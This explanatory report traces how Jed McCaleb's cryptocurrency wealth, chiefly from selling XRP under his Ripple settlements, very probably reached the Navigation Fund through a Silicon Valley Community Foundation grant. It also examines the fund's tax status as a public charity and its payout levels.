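# The founding of the Navigation Fund and the cryptocurrency wealth behind it

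## Who is Jed McCaleb, and which of his ventures made him rich?

The Navigation Fund is a grantmaking charity in California with about $1.3 billion in assets. Its money came from Jed McCaleb, a programmer who made a fortune in cryptocurrency. The money reached the fund through another charity, so the fund's accounts do not show how McCaleb earned it.

McCaleb was born in 1975, left the University of California, Berkeley without a degree, and has been starting companies and nonprofits since 2000. Four of them are relevant here: a file-sharing program, a bitcoin exchange and two payment networks with their own currencies. The bitcoin exchange, Mt. Gox, is by far the most famous, but his wealth very probably did not come from it. Ripple, one of the payment networks, is the only venture that clearly gave him wealth on the scale of the fund, and that wealth came more from the currency he kept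 when the company started than from the company itself.

### eDonkey2000

In 2000 McCaleb founded the company MetaMachine and released eDonkey2000, a program that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Sam Yagan joined the next year as chief executive, while McCaleb handled the technology. At its peak, the network had more than four million users at a time.

The record industry regarded this as mass copyright infringement. In September 2006 MetaMachine settled with the Recording Industry Association of America, agreeing to pay $30 million and stop distributing the software immediately. There seems to be no public figure for what McCaleb had earned from eDonkey2000 by then. He may have kept enough to live on while he tried other things, but given the size of the settlement, eDonkey2000 is unlikely to be the source of the money behind a billion-dollar charity.

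### Mt. Gox

The name Mt. Gox stands for "Magic: The Gathering Online eXchange". McCaleb bought the domain in 2007 for a site where players of the card game could trade cards, but he dropped the site after about three months. In July 2010 he read about bitcoin, found it hard to buy any, and put a bitcoin exchange on the idle domain. Customers deposited dollars or bitcoins, and the site matched buyers with sellers.

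The site grew faster than he wanted. On 18 January 2011 he emailed Mark Karpelès, a French developer living in Tokyo, to ask whether he would take it over for "very little up front" and a payout based on revenue, according to papers published in The Daily Beast's *Behind the Biggest Bitcoin Heist in History* (2016). Karpelès had signed by 3 February. Under the terms reported in The Daily Beast's *Who Pulled Off the Biggest Bitcoin Heist in History?*, a chapter from a book on the affair, Karpelès would pay nothing up front, and McCaleb would receive half of the profits for six months and keep a 12% stake. The contract also stated that McCaleb was uncertain whether the site complied with the law of any country, and it required Karpelès to cover him against legal action.

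The value of the half share of profits is not public. In the January email, McCaleb mentioned investors who wanted to put roughly $150,000 into the site, which gives some idea of its size at the time. The profit share could have been worth something, since Bitcoin's price climbed steeply during the six months it covered. But McCaleb said in 2014 that he had never received any profits from Karpelès, according to CoinDesk's *Mt. Gox Founder Claims He Lost $50k in Exchange's Collapse* (2014). It is unclear whether he meant the six-month share, dividends on the 12%, or both, in which case the sale earned him nothing.

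Mt. Gox became the largest bitcoin exchange in the world, then filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2014, reporting some 850,000 bitcoins missing. Karpelès later found about 200,000 of them in an old wallet. McCaleb said he lost around $50,000 in the collapse, which he had kept on the exchange in dollars. That figure is his word alone and covers only what he had left at Mt. Gox, so it doesn't show whether he owned bitcoins elsewhere, or how many.

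McCaleb's 12% stake in Mt. Gox looked worthless in 2014, when Sunlot Holdings, an investor group whose rescue plan he supported, offered one bitcoin for the whole company. Bitcoin's price later rose until the estate's remaining coins were worth far more than its debts. *Mt. Gox and the Surprising Redemption of Bitcoin's Biggest Villain* (Wieczner, 2018) explains that Japanese bankruptcy law fixed the creditors' claims at the 2014 price of $483 a bitcoin, and that most of any surplus would have gone to the shareholders. At the peak in December 2017, the estate held about $4.4 billion in assets against $430 million in claims. Twelve percent of the difference would have been a little under $480 million, before tax and other disputes.

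It never materialised. Creditors had already petitioned the Tokyo court to move the case from bankruptcy to "civil rehabilitation", which would let them share out the bitcoins themselves, and in 2018 the court agreed. Karpelès, who held the other 88%, said afterwards that there was "definitely no chance" of shareholders receiving anything. By then it was also uncertain whether McCaleb still owned the stake. The entrepreneur Brock Pierce claimed to have bought it about five years earlier and said that McCaleb agreed, while Karpelès said the sale had needed court approval and was never completed. De (2019), in *Brock Pierce, Mark Karpeles and the War of Words*, reported both positions and got no reply from McCaleb. Neither side gave a price. If Pierce did buy the shares around the time of the collapse, they probably cost him very little, judging by Sunlot's offer.

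Former customers have sued McCaleb over their losses. A Canadian class action from 2014 named him along with Karpelès and several companies, and the Ontario Superior Court dismissed it in 2016, according to CoinDesk's *Judge Dismisses Mt Gox Class Action Lawsuit in Canada* (2016). In May 2019, two former traders, Joseph Jones and Peter Steinmetz, sued McCaleb in California for fraudulent and negligent misrepresentation. They alleged that two security breaches in January 2011 had cost a user thousands of bitcoins, and that McCaleb knew, told nobody, and sold most of the business instead of repairing it. He called the idea "completely ridiculous" and wrote that the amount missing at the handover was "relatively minor", that Karpelès knew all about it, and that the site failed three years later because Karpelès ran it badly. CoinDesk's *Mt Gox Founder Hit With Lawsuit Over Alleged Fraudulent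 Misrepresentation* (2019) printed his full reply. How the suit ended is unclear, since the press seems to have covered the filing but no judgment or settlement.

The best evidence supports part of what each side said. It comes from WizSec, a group of Mt. Gox customers who spent years matching the exchange's leaked accounts against bitcoin's public transaction record. WizSec's *The 80,000 stolen MtGox bitcoins* (2020) dates the early theft to 1 March 2011, after the sale agreement but while McCaleb was still handing over the site. A hacker copied the file of keys that controlled the exchange's online wallet and emptied it of about 80,000 bitcoins, around a third of everything customers had deposited. McCaleb was holding the rest in a separate wallet. The theft was "relatively minor" in dollar value, about $62,000 in April 2011, but it left a large shortfall in the accounts. Customers did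 not learn of the theft. That April McCaleb emailed Karpelès ideas for covering the shortfall, such as buying bitcoins slowly or finding an investor, and added that "maybe you don't really need to worry about it".

WizSec's findings on the collapse favour McCaleb. The theft that ruined the exchange took more than 600,000 bitcoins. It began in September 2011, months after Karpelès had taken charge, when someone again stole the keys to the exchange's wallet. One can still argue, as The Daily Beast did, that starting out 80,000 bitcoins short set the company on a bad course. The smaller theft did not visibly enrich anyone, since the coins were still at the same address in 2020.

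No public evidence connects Mt. Gox money to McCaleb's philanthropy. Some could still have reached it, since he may have kept fees from the months when he ran the exchange, or bitcoins bought at 2010 prices, and these could have mixed with his other money. But nobody has documented such a holding, and the known terms of the sale suggest a small sum.

### Ripple and the first division of XRP

While he was handing over Mt. Gox, McCaleb was already working on an alternative to bitcoin. Computers around the world compete to add each batch of bitcoin transactions to a shared ledger, and the winner receives newly created bitcoins. This process, called mining, is how new bitcoins enter circulation, and it uses a great deal of electricity. In 2011 McCaleb started an online forum discussion titled "Bitcoin without mining". He then worked with two other engineers, David Schwartz and Arthur Britto,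 to write the software for what became the XRP Ledger. Its servers exchange messages until they agree on which transactions are valid, so there are no miners to reward with new coins.

XRP is not released gradually through mining, so the XRP Ledger's code created all 100 billion units at the launch in 2012, with a rule that there could never be more. The people who launched XRP therefore held the entire supply on the first day and could decide who got it, whereas early bitcoin users had to mine their coins or buy them.

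In September 2012 McCaleb, Britto and Chris Larsen, whom McCaleb had recruited as chief executive, formed the company now called Ripple (originally NewCoin). According to Ripple's *The Stand is Finally Out of Tacos*, the ledger's founders gave the company 80 billion XRP, and McCaleb, Britto and Larsen kept the other 20 billion, of which McCaleb got 9 billion. Ripple wrote this after a long quarrel with McCaleb, and its account is dismissive of his role in the business. But the quarrel was over his role and his sales of XRP, so there is no obvious reason to doubt these figures.

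XRP is a currency, not a share in Ripple, so owning it gives no claim on the company's profits and no vote in its decisions. Its value is whatever buyers will pay. In 2012 they would pay almost nothing, so McCaleb's 9 billion XRP were not worth much. Later, because he held so many, each one-cent rise in the price added $90 million to the value of those 9 billion units.

McCaleb left Ripple in mid-2013, less than a year after its founding, because his plans for it had diverged from the company's. He kept his XRP and sold it over the next nine years, except for what he gave away. He also agreed to sell his Ripple shares under the 2016 settlement, which governed how he disposed of his remaining XRP. The price of the shares is not public, so it is unclear how much they added to his wealth, but the XRP alone would account for a fortune of billions.

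### Stellar, and what McCaleb is worth now

In 2014 McCaleb and Joyce Kim founded the Stellar Development Foundation, a nonprofit that supports a payment network similar in purpose to Ripple's. The network opened on 31 July 2014 with the help of a $3 million loan from the payments company Stripe. It first ran on a version of the technology McCaleb had developed for Ripple, then switched in 2015 to a new method of agreeing on transactions. Its currency is the lumen, or XLM.

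It is unclear how much Stellar added to McCaleb's wealth, though press profiles tend to mention it alongside Ripple as if both had made him rich. The Stellar Development Foundation is a nonprofit and has no owners, so he could not have made money from it as he might have from shares in a company. He could have profited by holding lumens, as a founder plausibly would, but there appears to be no published figure for his holdings, nor firm confirmation that he has any. *An innovator's journey*, the foundation's own profile of him, describes him as its co-founder and then covers his later interests in space stations and AI. In 2017 McCaleb also launched Lightyear, a company building on the Stellar network, which merged with another firm, Chain, in 2018 to form Interstellar. How much he made from that, if anything, is also unknown.

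Forbes estimated McCaleb's net worth at $3.9 billion in May 2026, though an outside estimate of private holdings could be far off. He had sold the last of his XRP by 2022, so the figure has to reflect what he did with the proceeds and whatever else he owns. His other assets include Vast, a space-station company he founded in 2021 and was still funding alone in 2023. The value of a private company like Vast is largely guesswork until someone else buys a stake.

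### Gifts to AI research before the fund

McCaleb funded AI research long before the Navigation Fund existed. His earliest large gift on record was XRP, then worth about $500,000, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that was among the first organisations to work on keeping highly capable AI from causing a catastrophe. The gift made him one of the institute's largest donors, and he joined its advisory board.

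In February 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced McCaleb as a new donor. The amount he gave is unclear. He has also made grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends projects to a few wealthy donors, chiefly the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and lets them make the final decision.

These gifts show that his interest in AI goes back well before the $1.3 billion, but only the first is evidence of where the money came from, because the institute received XRP itself. The donation to OpenAI may have been in dollars, which could have come from anything he owned.

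## How was his XRP turned into money, and how much had to go to charity?

McCaleb sold about 5.7 billion of his 9 billion XRP for roughly $3.1 billion. He sold it in small daily amounts, under limits he had agreed with Ripple. The 2016 settlement also committed him to giving 2 billion XRP to charity. There seems to be no public record of which charity received them or how much they sold for, but several numbers suggest it was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF), the Californian charity that later gave the Navigation Fund $1.309 billion.

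### Leaving Ripple

The New York Observer reported that McCaleb left Ripple after he tried to remove Larsen as chief executive and the board voted five to one to keep Larsen, with only McCaleb against. McCaleb called the article too inaccurate and biased to comment on, according to CoinDesk's *'Bad Blood' Between Ripple and Stellar Aired in Tell-All Report* (2015). He did not say which parts were wrong. Some of the people who spoke to the Observer had invested in Ripple.

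He left in June 2013 with his XRP and his shares. On 21 May 2014 he wrote on a forum for XRP holders that he would start selling all his remaining XRP in two weeks, and that he was announcing it first out of respect for the community. CoinDesk (2014) reported that the price fell by at least 40% on each of the three largest XRP exchanges. The news service Finextra put the drop over the following day at as much as 65%, according to CryptoGlobe's *Jed McCaleb, Co-Founder of Ripple and Stellar, Reportedly Stepping Up Sales* (2018). The price fell well before the planned sales were due to start, so the announcement alone caused the drop.

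The sale itself could have done more damage. A currency's quoted price is only the price of the latest trade, and a limited number of buyers are waiting near it. A very large seller uses up the best offers and then has to accept worse ones, while other holders see the price falling and try to sell before it falls further. McCaleb had started with 9 billion XRP, or 9% of the total supply. Ripple still owned more than half of the supply in 2019, so in 2014 his 9 billion would have been at least 18% of the XRP the company did not hold. Ripple also had reason to worry, because a collapse would have wiped out most of the value of its own XRP.

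### The first agreement and the lawsuit

In August 2014 Ripple announced that McCaleb had accepted limits on his sales. He could sell up to $10,000 worth of XRP a week in the first year and $20,000 a week in the next three, or about $3.6 million over four years. After that, the limits were set in XRP instead of dollars and were much looser.

The agreement was in dispute within a year. In April 2015 the cryptocurrency exchange Bitstamp was holding about $1 million that more than one party claimed, and asked a federal court in California to decide who should get it. Ripple alleged that McCaleb had broken the 2014 agreement and worked with family members to sell XRP outside its limits, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Settles $1 Million Lawsuit With Former Executive and Founder*. McCaleb denied it. Stellar joined the case in August with its own claims against Ripple and Bitstamp.

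No judge ruled on whether McCaleb had broken the agreement. The parties settled in February 2016, and two months later the judge dismissed all their claims for good. According to the *Amended Joint Stipulation and Order to Dismiss This Action With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016), Stellar received the $942,138 that Bitstamp had paid into court, and Ripple received 96.3 million XRP that it had deposited there. The result looks much like a sale to Ripple at just under one cent per XRP.

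McCaleb wrote that the settlement showed he had "fully complied" with the earlier agreement. A settlement can't show that, but this one did give him looser limits, at least at first, and Ripple agreed to pay Bitstamp's legal fees. Ripple would probably have demanded more if it had been confident of winning.

### The 2016 settlement

The court order does not include the settlement, so the public terms come from Ripple's announcement, which The Daily Hodl's *Ripple Sends 100,000,000 XRP to Former CTO Jed McCaleb* (2019) quotes at length, and from a blog post McCaleb published the next day. Ripple and McCaleb had just spent a year in court against each other, yet their accounts agree on the main points, so there is little reason to doubt them.

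McCaleb had to put 2 billion XRP into a donor-advised fund of his choice. The other 5.3 billion or so that he and his children had left went into an account at Ripple. He still owned it, but Ripple controlled when he could take it out. He also sold the rest of his Ripple shares, and wrote that Ripple had to find him a buyer "at a great price".

The new limits depended on how much XRP other people were trading. If 100 million XRP changed hands on an average day, a 0.5% limit allowed sales of 500,000 XRP a day. The table compares the two agreements, with years counted from August 2014 for the first and February 2016 for the second.

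| Year of the agreement | 2014 limit on McCaleb | 2016 limit on McCaleb and the charity together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 a week | 0.5% of average daily volume |
| 2 and 3 | $20,000 a week | 0.75% |
| 4 | $20,000 a week | 1% |
| 5 and 6 | 750 million XRP a year | 1.5% |
| 7 | 1 billion XRP a year | 1.5% |
| 8 onwards | 2 billion XRP a year | 1.5% |

McCaleb said these terms were better because the limit was already higher and would rise with trading. That was true in 2016, but the advantage may not have lasted. From August 2018, the old agreement would have let him sell 750 million XRP a year. In the four years to May 2020, he sold only 819 million in total, according to The Block's *Ripple co-founder Jed McCaleb has sold over $175 million worth of XRP* (2020).

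Ripple described the gift as a requirement, while McCaleb wrote that he could "finally" donate 2 billion XRP, which the 2014 agreement had prevented. These accounts can both be true, since he had given XRP away before any limits existed. *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (Southurst, 2014) reported one such gift, made in January 2014 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He named that institute and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, as causes he wanted to keep funding. The 2 billion XRP gift did not increase the amount that could be sold each day, because the charity shared his limit and any XRP it sold reduced what he could sell that day.

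### What a donor-advised fund does

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. The donor gives the sponsor money or other assets and takes the tax deduction that year. The sponsor then legally owns the assets, and the donor cannot take them back. The sponsor can sell them, invest the proceeds and make grants to other charities, and it normally follows the donor's advice about which ones. The law sets no minimum annual payout for an account, so the money can stay there for a long time. InfluenceWatch notes this as a common criticism of SVCF.

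Donating an asset that has risen in value has a second tax advantage. The Conversation's *Charities take digital money now* gives the example of a couple who buy shares at $1 each and donate them when they are worth $1,000. They can deduct the full $1,000 per share, and nobody pays tax on the $999 gain. If they sold the shares and gave the cash instead, the deduction would do little more than cancel out the gain. The same rules apply to cryptocurrency, which the US tax authority has treated as investment property since 2014.

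McCaleb's XRP had cost him next to nothing, so almost all of its value was gain. The size of his deduction depends on when he made the gift, and that date is not public. XRP was valued at about a cent in the 2015 lawsuit and was worth six-tenths of a cent at the start of 2017. A gift of 2 billion XRP in 2016 would have been worth roughly $12 million to $20 million. By the last day of 2017, at $2.32 each, the same XRP would have been worth $4.6 billion. The increase would not have added to McCaleb's deduction, but the charity would have owed no tax on it.

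### The sell-off, 2016 to 2022

McCaleb's sales were small for the first two years. Then, in September 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that his daily sales had risen from between 20,000 and 40,000 XRP to around 500,000, and at one point to more than 750,000, which it put at about 35 times his limit. He replied that he was "not selling more than I have agreed to with Ripple". XRP's price fell about 15% that day, and investingLive's *Jed McCaleb dramatically increases sales* called the report one of the reasons.

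The disagreement may have been about which trades counted towards the average. The Journal counted trades on the XRP Ledger itself, which its figures imply came to about 3 to 5 million XRP a day. Far more XRP changed hands on outside exchanges. If those trades counted, 500,000 XRP a day would have been within the limit once total trading reached about 67 million a day. Ripple also kept releasing XRP to him, including 100 million in September 2019, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought he was breaking the settlement.

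McCaleb told The Block in 2020 that his sales had "no impact on the market", since everyone knew they were coming. That is probably too strong, because steady selling has to push the price down a little. But Ripple sold about $421 million worth of XRP in the first half of 2019 alone, compared with the $175 million The Block counted for McCaleb over four years.

He sold his last 1.1 million XRP on 17 July 2022. There are two public estimates of his total proceeds. Whale Alert, a service that tracks large cryptocurrency transfers, counted 5.7 billion XRP sold for $3.14 billion, as Gogo (2022) reported in *Ripple Founder Jed McCaleb Pocketed $3.1B in 'Mind Blowing' Gains*. That is an average of 55 cents each. The researcher Leonidas Hadjiloizou estimated $3.09 billion plus 708 bitcoins, according to The Daily Hodl's *Ripple Co-Founder Jed McCaleb Completes 9,000,000,000 XRP Sell-Off* (2022).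 The bitcoins were worth about $16 million at the time, so the two totals differ by about 1%. Both estimates were made by tracking his accounts on the same public ledger, so they could share the same mistakes, and neither allows for tax.

Whale Alert tracked sales of 5.7 billion XRP, which leaves 3.3 billion of the original 9 billion unexplained. The 2 billion for charity are very probably part of that 3.3 billion. McCaleb had 5.3 billion XRP of his own at the settlement and none in July 2022. If the tracked sales included the charity's 2 billion, only 3.7 billion would be his own, and at least 1.6 billion XRP would have left his closely watched accounts unnoticed. More likely, the tracked sales consist of his 5.3 billion plus about 0.4 billion that he sold before the settlement.

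That leaves about 1.3 billion XRP, which he must have parted with before February 2016. Some were gifts, and AMBCrypto's *Why 2020 was the best year for the fattest XRP whale* cites an earlier Whale Alert count of about 140 million XRP donated, though it is unclear to whom. He may have sold others early, in sales that nobody tracked. This hardly matters for his fortune, since 1.3 billion XRP were worth only about $13 million at the 2015 price.

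### Selling after the regulators sued

In December 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Ripple, Larsen and Ripple's chief executive, Brad Garlinghouse, alleging that they had sold XRP illegally as an unregistered investment. It did not sue McCaleb, who paused his sales for almost a month and then resumed them.

Protos' *Ripple co-founder finally empties XRP wallet after 8-year dumping spree* (2022) accused McCaleb of "brazenly" selling most of his XRP after he knew about the SEC's case. CryptoRank reported that John Deaton, a lawyer who advocated for XRP holders, complained that McCaleb had made $2 billion while his former partners were spending $150 million to save the company he had co-founded.

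The critics are right about the amounts. Whale Alert had counted 2.25 billion XRP sold by the end of 2020, so about 3.45 billion were sold over the following year and a half. Its dollar figures for the earlier sales are inconsistent, but they imply that the later sales raised roughly $2.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Around four-fifths of the money therefore came after the lawsuit.

McCaleb answered in March 2025 that he had begun selling long before the SEC sued and had told XRP holders in advance so that they could sell before he did. He saw selling without telling anyone as the alternative, according to Benjamin (2025) in *Stellar Founder Jed McCaleb Breaks Silence on Controversial XRP Sales*. The settlement supports his account of the pace, since his limit had risen to 1.5% in February 2020, before the lawsuit, and allowed larger sales whenever trading picked up. Ripple was still sending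 him the XRP, including one payment of 408 million worth about $420 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Ripple transfers another $420 million in XRP for co-founder Jed McCaleb*. By July 2022 his sales were so regular that Hadjiloizou predicted the final day of selling a week ahead and was off by one day.

The formula limited how much he could sell, but nothing in the published terms required him to sell. His pause shows that he could stop. He had announced in 2014 that he would sell all his XRP, so the timing of the lawsuit does not make his plan look opportunistic, but he still chose to continue it in 2021.

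### Where did the 2 billion charitable XRP go?

CoinDesk reported in 2016 that the charity was still undisclosed. SVCF does not comment on individual donors, according to the Associated Press' *Where tech, politics & giving meet*, so the case that SVCF was the charity depends on its published totals.

At the end of 2017, SVCF held nearly $4.5 billion in cryptocurrency, about a third of its investments. If it was all XRP, then at $2.32 each SVCF held about 1.9 billion XRP, very close to the size of McCaleb's gift. SVCF also disclosed that more than 45% of its investments were under restrictions that would prevent it from turning them into cash at any point in 2018. The daily limit in the settlement could have been one of those restrictions, but others must have applied too, because cryptocurrency made up only about a third of the investments.

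SVCF's reported assets fell from $13.5 billion to $8.9 billion in 2018. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation Assets Plunge $4.6 Billion* (2019) reports that SVCF said the fall was due "entirely" to valuing its cryptocurrency at the price on the day it received each gift, instead of the price at the end of the year. For this change to lower its assets that much, the coins must have been worth very little when SVCF received them. That would fit XRP donated in 2016 at around a cent, but not coins donated during the boom of late 2017.

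Larsen is the main alternative source of SVCF's XRP. He also started with 9 billion XRP, and he has said, in comments that appear in LittleSis' *Investor in Chris Larsen*, that he gave some to SVCF from 2013 onwards. XRP from those years would have been just as cheap when SVCF received it, so his gifts and McCaleb's would look the same in the accounts. But Larsen would have had to give more than a fifth of his XRP to account for the whole holding, whereas McCaleb's contract required him to give some sponsor almost exactly the amount SVCF held. SVCF's later grant to McCaleb's own fund makes him an even more likely source. It seems very probable that SVCF received most or all of the 2 billion, but no public document confirms it.

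The sale dates are harder to establish. SVCF still held cryptocurrency worth $815 million at the end of 2018. At the September 2018 price of 45 cents, that would be about 1.8 billion XRP, which suggests that SVCF had sold little by then. ForkLog quotes Hadjiloizou as writing in January 2021 that McCaleb had once paused his own sales so that a charity he had given XRP to could sell, so some of the donated XRP had been sold by January 2021.

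The 2 billion XRP could have brought in anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to well over a billion, depending on the sale price. At the 21 cents McCaleb averaged up to May 2020, the proceeds would have been about $420 million. At his overall average of 55 cents, they would have been $1.1 billion, and at the roughly 70 to 75 cents he averaged after the SEC sued, about $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

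## How was the Navigation Fund set up, and what kind of legal body is it?

The Navigation Fund began in 2022 as the Further Future Foundation, a nonprofit with almost no money. In 2023, SVCF gave it $1.309 billion. For tax purposes the fund is almost certainly a public charity, though people often call it a private foundation. A private foundation with its assets would have to pay out about $65 million a year, but the fund granted only $35.1 million in 2024.

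### Dates and names

Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, a database entry built from tax filings, lists 2022 as the year the fund was formed and Further Future Foundation as one of its other names. The fund filed only a Form 990-N for 2022, a short notice for charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised it as tax-exempt in March 2023, according to Holdings' *Navigation Charitable Fund*. By late October 2023, it was public as the Navigation Fund, with a website and several job openings.

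The Navigation Fund's legal name is now Navigation Charitable Fund, though it is unclear when the name changed. SVCF reported its 2023 grant under the name Further Future Foundation, so either the name changed after the grant or SVCF had not updated its records.

The Navigation Fund was founded before November 2023, the date often given. By then the fund had already been tax-exempt for eight months, and Cause IQ had posted its 2022 filing by 7 November. The November date appears in *The Navigation Fund*, a wiki entry by Eevee🔹 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, and probably reflects when forum readers first heard of the fund. The fund's president, David Coman-Hidy, received $80,062 in 2023 and $360,904 in 2024. If his salary was the same in both years, he started around October 2023, which suggests the fund began working slightly before November.

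### The grant from SVCF

SVCF gave away $5.08 billion in 2023, according to GrantWatch's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, so about a quarter of its grant money that year went to one organisation with three employees. The next two largest grants listed in Kindora's *About Silicon Valley Community Foundation* are $586 million and $576 million, both to research institutes in the Chan Zuckerberg network.

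SVCF took in $1.24 billion in new gifts during 2023, less than the amount of this grant. At least some of the grant must therefore have come from assets it already held, which fits a donation made years earlier. The grant was exactly $1,309,000,000, which suggests that SVCF paid in cash, since a block of XRP or shares would rarely be worth a whole number of millions on the day of the transfer.

SVCF labelled the grant "Sciences", which may reflect an early plan for the Further Future Foundation or just the fund's IRS category, science and technology research. The label is a poor guide to how the fund first used the money, because the fund's 2023 programme descriptions cover farm animal welfare, criminal justice and climate change.

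### What the tax returns show about the money

The table combines figures from Cause IQ and Grantable, another site that republishes data from tax returns.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,313.2 million | $19.0 million |
| Expenses, including grants | $5.1 million | $39.3 million |
| Grants | $4.1 million | $35.1 million |
| Total assets at year end | $1,308.1 million | $1,289.5 million |

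With the usual extension, the fund's return for 2025 would have been due in mid-November 2026. It does not seem to be public yet.

These totals give only a rough idea of what the fund owns. Its 2024 revenue was all investment income and came to about 1.5% of its assets. The fund does not seem to have held most of its money in short-term US government debt, which paid about 5% for most of that year and would have earned the whole endowment roughly $65 million. It also does not seem to have held most of its money in shares valued at market prices, because its total assets fell by $18.6 million in a year when US shares rose by more than 20%. That fall was close to the $20.4 million by which spending exceeded income.

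A large part of the endowment was therefore probably in assets that earned little income and stayed at a fixed value in the accounts. A stake in a private company would fit that description. The obvious candidate is Voltage Park, the AI chip rental company launched as the fund's wholly owned subsidiary, but the published totals don't show how much the fund invested in it.

Some sites give the fund a much larger income. Holdings reports annual revenue of $441.4 million, while Granted's *Navigation Charitable Fund* lists the same number as "annual income" beside revenue of $19 million. The $441.4 million is probably gross receipts, which include the full price of any investment sold without subtracting its cost. If so, about $422 million of it is the original cost of investments the fund sold or cashed in, not a second huge donation. That total could count the same money several times if the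 fund kept buying short-term debt and replacing it as it matured.

### Public charity or private foundation?

US law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, usually by showing broad public support. Private foundations must distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year and pay a 1.39% tax on investment income. A foundation and its insiders together generally cannot own more than a fifth of a business. Private foundations must also name their large donors and itemise their investments in public returns, whereas a public charity can keep donors' names private and report its investments in broad categories.

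There is strong evidence that the fund is a public charity. Its 2023 return, which the IRS received on 15 November 2024, is a Form 990, whereas private foundations must file Form 990-PF. Holdings also classes the fund as a public charity. If the fund were a private foundation, full ownership of Voltage Park would probably break the limit on such foundations' business holdings, though that limit has exceptions.

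The main contrary evidence is Grantable's profile, which labels the 2024 return a 990-PF. That label is very probably a mistake, perhaps a default for grantmakers. The profile's fields for a private foundation's required payout are blank, and Grantable's *Climate Change Grants* attributes the same year's figures to a Form 990.

The IRS requires public charities to attach Schedule A to Form 990 to show which kind of public charity they are and how they calculate their public support. The database entries do not include the fund's Schedule A, so its reliance on broad public support to qualify as a public charity is an inference. The other routes, such as being a school, hospital or church, plainly don't fit.

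### How one donor's money can count as public support

To pass the usual public support test, a charity must get at least a third of its support from the public over the current year and the previous four. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The 2% limit doesn't apply to grants from other public charities, according to Morgan Lewis' *IRS and Treasury Department Release Notice Regarding Donor Advised Funds*.

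Adler & Colvin's *IRS Provides Limited Guidance Donor Advised Funds* (2017) gives the simplest example. A charity that gets all its money directly from one person is a private foundation, but it is a public charity if that person gives the money through a donor-advised fund, because the support then comes from the fund's sponsor, which is itself a public charity.

The Navigation Fund received about $1.332 billion in support in 2023 and 2024, including investment income, and 98% of it came from SVCF's grant. The fund easily passes the public support test if the full grant counts. If the IRS treated the grant as one person's gift, only about $27 million of it would count, and the fund would fail by a wide margin.

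The existing rules make one exception, which is that money a donor gives to one charity but earmarks for another still counts as the donor's. Such an earmark would be hard to show here if the money came from XRP given to SVCF years before the fund existed.

For its first five years, a new charity also only has to show that it can reasonably expect to pass the public support test. For one formed in 2022, that period runs through 2026. The SVCF grant then lets the fund pass until 2028, when the grant drops out of the five-year calculation. If investment income stays near $19 million a year, the fund would need about $48 million in new public support between 2024 and 2028 to reach one third. A looser version of the test requires only 10%, or about $11 million, if the charity also actively seeks public support. Passing in one year also covers the next, so failing in 2028 would put the fund's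 status at risk from 2029.

Another grant from SVCF would solve the problem, and donations from the public would help. The fund already collects some through its page on the donation site Every.org, *The Navigation Fund*, which raises money for campaigns against battery cages for hens.

### Has the IRS closed this route?

In December 2017, the IRS proposed closing this loophole in Notice 2017-73. A grant from a donor-advised fund would count as a gift from the person who put the money in, and all anonymous gifts would count as coming from a single person. The IRS wanted to stop donors from using these accounts "to circumvent the excise tax rules" for private foundations, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *IRS Notice Provides Guidance on Use of Donor Advised Funds for Pledges* (2017).

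Progress since then has been slow. The IRS and the Treasury added the subject to their yearly list of planned guidance in November 2022, according to JD Supra, and it was still on the list in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2024-2025 Priority Guidance Plan*. The IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966* (2023) proposes rules for a different problem, improper payments out of the accounts.

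The next list, the *2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* (Kies and Bessent, 2025), kept the rules on improper payments but dropped the public support item. Kies and Bessent wrote that some omitted projects might return in a later year, while EY (2025) called it unclear whether the work would continue. In May 2026 the Council on Foundations (2026), an association of grantmakers, told the government that it supported further work on donor-advised funds in general. The IRS does not appear to have formally proposed or adopted the 2017 change as a regulation, so SVCF's grant still counts in full.

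### What difference does it make?

The fund had $1.308 billion at the end of 2023. A private foundation with those assets would have to pay out about 5% a year, or $65 million. The fund granted $35.1 million in 2024, or 2.7%. A private foundation can also count reasonable running costs for its charitable work, but even if all $39.3 million of the fund's expenses counted, it would have been about $26 million short. The comparison is slightly unfair to a new organisation, because a private foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out each year's amount. The Navigation Fund's *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems* now advertises grants of over $60 million a year, which would be close to 5%.

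Some of the $35.1 million may not have reached working charities in 2024. Based on the totals in Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, the largest grant, $15.4 million, appears to have gone to Vanguard Charitable, another sponsor of donor-advised funds. The fund may use its account there to pass grants on. In 2023 it gave Vanguard Charitable $1.75 million for criminal justice reform, and it described $1.6 million in criminal justice grants to 14 organisations that year.

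The best argument for the fund's structure is that it lets staff take their time choosing grants. A new team of three employees would have struggled to find $65 million of good grants in its first full year, and a fixed minimum payout might have pushed it to make weak ones. Public charity status also makes it easier to work with other donors' money and to own a company such as Voltage Park.

Taxes were probably also a reason for starting with a public charity. A donor who gives cryptocurrency to SVCF can usually deduct its full market value, but one who gives it directly to a private foundation can usually deduct only what it cost.

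The argument against this arrangement is that the stricter rules exist for charities that depend on one rich donor, as this one very probably does. Routing the money through SVCF changed its tax treatment without adding any donors. It also made the money harder to trace, because SVCF had to disclose the grant but not whose account it came from. A donor may have taken a deduction years ago, but the public still has no guarantee of when the money will be spent.

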